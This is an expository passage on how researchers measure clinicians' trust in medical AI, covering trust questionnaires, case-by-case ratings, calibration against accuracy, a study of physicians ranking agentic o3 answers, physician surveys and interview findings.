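Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the most widely used questionnaires, the Trust in Automation Scale, in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Some statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and others express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that the scale had never been comprehensively validated. In two studies covering a range of AI applications, they found it valid and reliable. They also tested a short form, because twelve items are often too many to ask repeatedly.

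Newer scales divide trust into parts. The Trust in AI Scale has 30 statements in six groups, covering qualities such as ability, integrity and transparency. The Trust of Automated Systems Test separates how well people think they understand a system from how well they think it performs. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave both scales to 418 British adults, whose answers were consistent within each scale.

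None of these results establishes how the scales work among clinicians. Suppose two radiologists agree that a tool misses few aneurysms but raises many false alarms. The one thinking of the misses might call it dependable, while the one thinking of the false alarms might not. Their scores would differ even though they believe the same things about the tool.

Some questions are also hard to apply to software. *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, a 2021 review, describes pathologists who trusted an AI application called SMILY more than a conventional one, partly because they rated it higher on "benevolence". Benevolence is a familiar reason to trust a colleague, but it is unclear what pathologists mean by it when they rate a program.

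### Ratings of individual cases

Investigators can instead ask for a rating after each piece of advice. Ventura's participants saw an AI's output on 15 pictures of skin lesions. For each one, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants seem to have treated the three questions as nearly the same. If clinicians do too, investigators would lose little by asking only how likely the advice is to be right. They could then check whether about 70% of the recommendations a clinician rates at 70% are correct.

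The case ratings also depended more on what participants had seen. Each participant saw one of five sets of pictures, and the AI's accuracy varied between sets. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust but only 0.2% of the variation in scores on the Trust in AI Scale afterwards. The average score on that scale barely changed, from 3.93 out of 5 before the task to 3.89 after it. The participants were lay people who each saw 15 cases, so clinicians who use a tool for months may adjust their general opinion more.

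### Setting trust against measured accuracy

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the tool performs. Ventura and colleagues tested this partly by converting scores on the general scale to a range from 0 to 1 and comparing them with the AI's accuracy. But an average of 0.73 on a scale of agreement does not mean that people expected the AI to be right 73% of the time. The researchers suspect that some of the matches were due to chance.

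Even a direct estimate of overall accuracy is not enough. In this invented example, software marks equal numbers of pneumothoraces and rib fractures on a hospital's chest X-rays. Three physicians each rate their general trust in it as 5 out of 7, then estimate how many marks of each kind are correct.

| | Pneumothorax marks right | Fracture marks right | Average | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
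| Measured | 90% | 50% | 70% | |
| Physician A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0 points |
| Physician B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 20 points |
| Physician C | 50% | 90% | 70% | 40 points |

All three physicians have the same trust score and the right overall estimate, but only physician A knows which marks to check most carefully. Physician C is likely to accept wrong fracture marks and waste time doubting correct pneumothorax marks.

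The hospital would need a separate question about films the software leaves unmarked. In the survey of 56 clinicians using a fracture-detection tool, many more felt reassured when the tool marked a film than when it left one unmarked. The hospital also needs enough confirmed cases of each condition to measure the tool's accuracy.

### Physicians' rankings of agentic AI

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' opinions of AI advice with its correctness. An agentic model can use tools such as literature searches and clinical calculators while it reasons, and the one in this study showed those steps. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases from medical examinations, textbooks and similar sources, without knowing which model had produced which answer.

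For each case, a physician judged the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model with and without tools. The physician then ranked the final answers from those two versions and the older GPT-4o by willingness to adopt them. The investigators counted first place as trust and second or third place as distrust. Another language model checked whether each answer contained the reference answer.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools | If physicians ranked at random |
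|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 205 | 245 | |
| Wrong answers ranked first ("over-reliance") | 49 (24%) | 67 (27%) | 33% |
| Right answers | 110 | 70 | |
| Right answers not ranked first ("aversion") | 5 (5%) | 37 (53%) | 67% |

Over-reliance is a share of the wrong answers, and aversion is a share of the right ones. Physicians trusted wrong advice in 49 cases, which is 24% of the wrong answers but 16% of all 315 cases.

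Neither the over-reliance rate nor the aversion rate measures what physicians would do with a patient. Physicians always had to rank one model first, so if all three models named pneumonia when the patient had a clot in the lung, the top choice would still count as over-reliance. If all three correctly named the clot, ranking two of them lower would count as aversion, so some of the 53% may reflect a preference for another correct answer. The physicians also gave no diagnosis of their own beforehand, so the investigators could not see whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

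The results on reasoning are more worrying. Physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 265 cases, but its answer was right in only 110, so in at least 155 cases they preferred reasoning that led to an answer scored as wrong. They also preferred its reasoning in at least 48 of the 49 cases of over-reliance, so being able to inspect the steps did not help them catch those errors. The scoring may partly explain this, since an answer can be clinically sensible without matching an examination's answer key.

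Preference for the agentic model's reasoning varied by task, from 79% of diagnostic cases to 90% of treatment cases. The comparison with correctness pools the tasks, so it can't show whether more trust in the model was justified for treatment cases.

### Surveys that separate uses of AI

Surveys of clinicians usually ask about "AI" in general, which can mean anything from a note-taking program to a proposed diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) is more informative because it lists 17 uses. It covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, of whom 1,342 answered the question about uses. Among them, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The summary's figure of over 80% of physicians using AI professionally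 includes 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered, while 72% reported at least one use.

The widely repeated figure that 74% of US clinicians fear losing skills to AI comes from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). The research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels on 11–14 March 2026. The question, as printed, was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", and 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned. The report describes them as anticipating that deskilling will be one of the greatest risks of overreliance on AI, and TechTarget's *Survey* repeats this. But clinicians can be concerned about deskilling without expecting it to happen.

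In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) defines deskilling as growing overreliance that reduces clinicians' skills and their ability to spot errors independently. This definition combines a behaviour with its supposed result, and it is unclear whether respondents saw it. The American Medical Association's higher figure of 88% for concern about skill loss includes physicians who were only "mildly" concerned.

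The two surveys also give different figures for diagnosis. In the Ipsos survey, 41% of doctors used AI for "diagnosis support or checking drug interactions", while the American Medical Association's figure for diagnosis was 17%. Much of the gap could be because the Ipsos answer combines two uses, so it includes doctors who only use AI to check drug interactions.

About 73% of clinicians in the Ipsos survey were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an AI answer was clinically valid without consulting another source, but nobody tested whether they could. In the knee MRI experiment, every clinician the researchers asked denied that the AI had misled them, so this kind of confidence is poor evidence of skill. In its report, Wolters Kluwer names UpToDate, a clinical reference it sells, as a trusted place to verify AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in these concerns.

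Clinicians' use of AI is an equally poor measure of their trust. In a survey of 519 clinicians by epocrates, a medical reference company, 82% called lack of trust a problem, compared with 89% of those who used AI. Users may have encountered more errors or had more reason to think about the question. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, also reports frequent use alongside concern about accuracy.

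None of these figures is broken down by disease, and a physician who trusts software to find a large pneumothorax but not a small one could not report that difference.

### What interviews add

In interviews, clinicians can attach conditions to their trust. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* found that senior clinicians distinguished between AI as a source of preliminary information and as a partner in the decision. A cardiologist said a tool would first have to be shown to work on the hospital's own patients. On a general trust scale, this cardiologist might choose a middling score, which would look the same as indifference.

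Trust can also depend on colleagues. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports interviews with 11 health professionals about a tool they might use in future. Ten said they would need evidence of its validity, and five considered whether colleagues trusted and used it. If a department adopts a tool because colleagues trust and use it, its members' trust scores could rise together without anyone having checked the tool's accuracy.

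Scales also can't record that a clinician accepted only part of a recommendation. In the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o, partial acceptance was the most common response to a red alert. A clinician might accept the suggested diagnosis but reject the drug because the patient can't afford it, or follow the easy part of the advice and ignore the urgent part. Interviewers could find out which of these happened by going through recent alerts with her.

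The physicians' notes in the agentic AI study suggest what clinicians look for in a model's reasoning. When physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning, the main reason was a cited guideline or paper in 45% of cases, a link to the relevant part of the image in 26%, and the model's correction of its own mistake in 25%. When they rejected it, their most common complaint was circular or excessive reasoning. In 15 of the 50 rejected cases, the problem was that the model had misapplied the evidence it found, so a citation helps only if the clinician checks that it supports the advice.

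Interviews are better evidence of what clinicians want from software than of how it affects them. The professionals in the heart disease study described a tool they had not yet used, and the airline pilots in the simulator remembered cues that had never appeared.

### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

People's general opinions of a tool have only weakly predicted how much they follow it. Students in the flight task underrated their aid yet followed most of its wrong instructions, although the more doubtful students followed fewer. Radiologists who thought less of advice labelled as AI were no less influenced by it. In the experiment with meaningless patient labels, physicians who rated the classification as more reliable did not follow it detectably more.

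*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, includes the argument that people act as if they trust something when distrusting it would have worse consequences for them. For radiologists, one such consequence is a possible lawsuit.

Opinions about a particular recommendation seem to predict acceptance better. Yan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between preferring the agentic model's reasoning and ranking its answer highly. Physicians ranked the answer first in 58% of cases when they preferred the reasoning, compared with 2% when they rejected the reasoning. But the same person made both judgements about the same output, and the ranking was only a stated intention. Benk and Sokol note that researchers often measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, such as by counting how often people follow the AI. A study that does this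 can't test whether one predicts the other.

Clinicians' initial agreement with the software can also make their trust ratings correlate with whether their final answers match its answers, even if trust has no influence on their decisions. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Suppose a physician agrees with the software from the start in 80 of 100 cases and rates her trust at 90 each time. In the other 20, she rates it at 40 and then follows the software in a random half. Her trust ratings would have a correlation of 0.67 with whether her final answer matched the software's, but they would not predict which of the 20 conflicting recommendations she accepted.

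To test whether a clinician's stated trust predicts whether she follows the software's advice, investigators should use only cases where she first disagreed with it, and should analyze right and wrong advice separately. They should ask her how likely the advice is to be right before she makes her final decision. The question might itself prompt her to check the advice, so they should omit it in a random half of the cases and compare her decisions with and without it.
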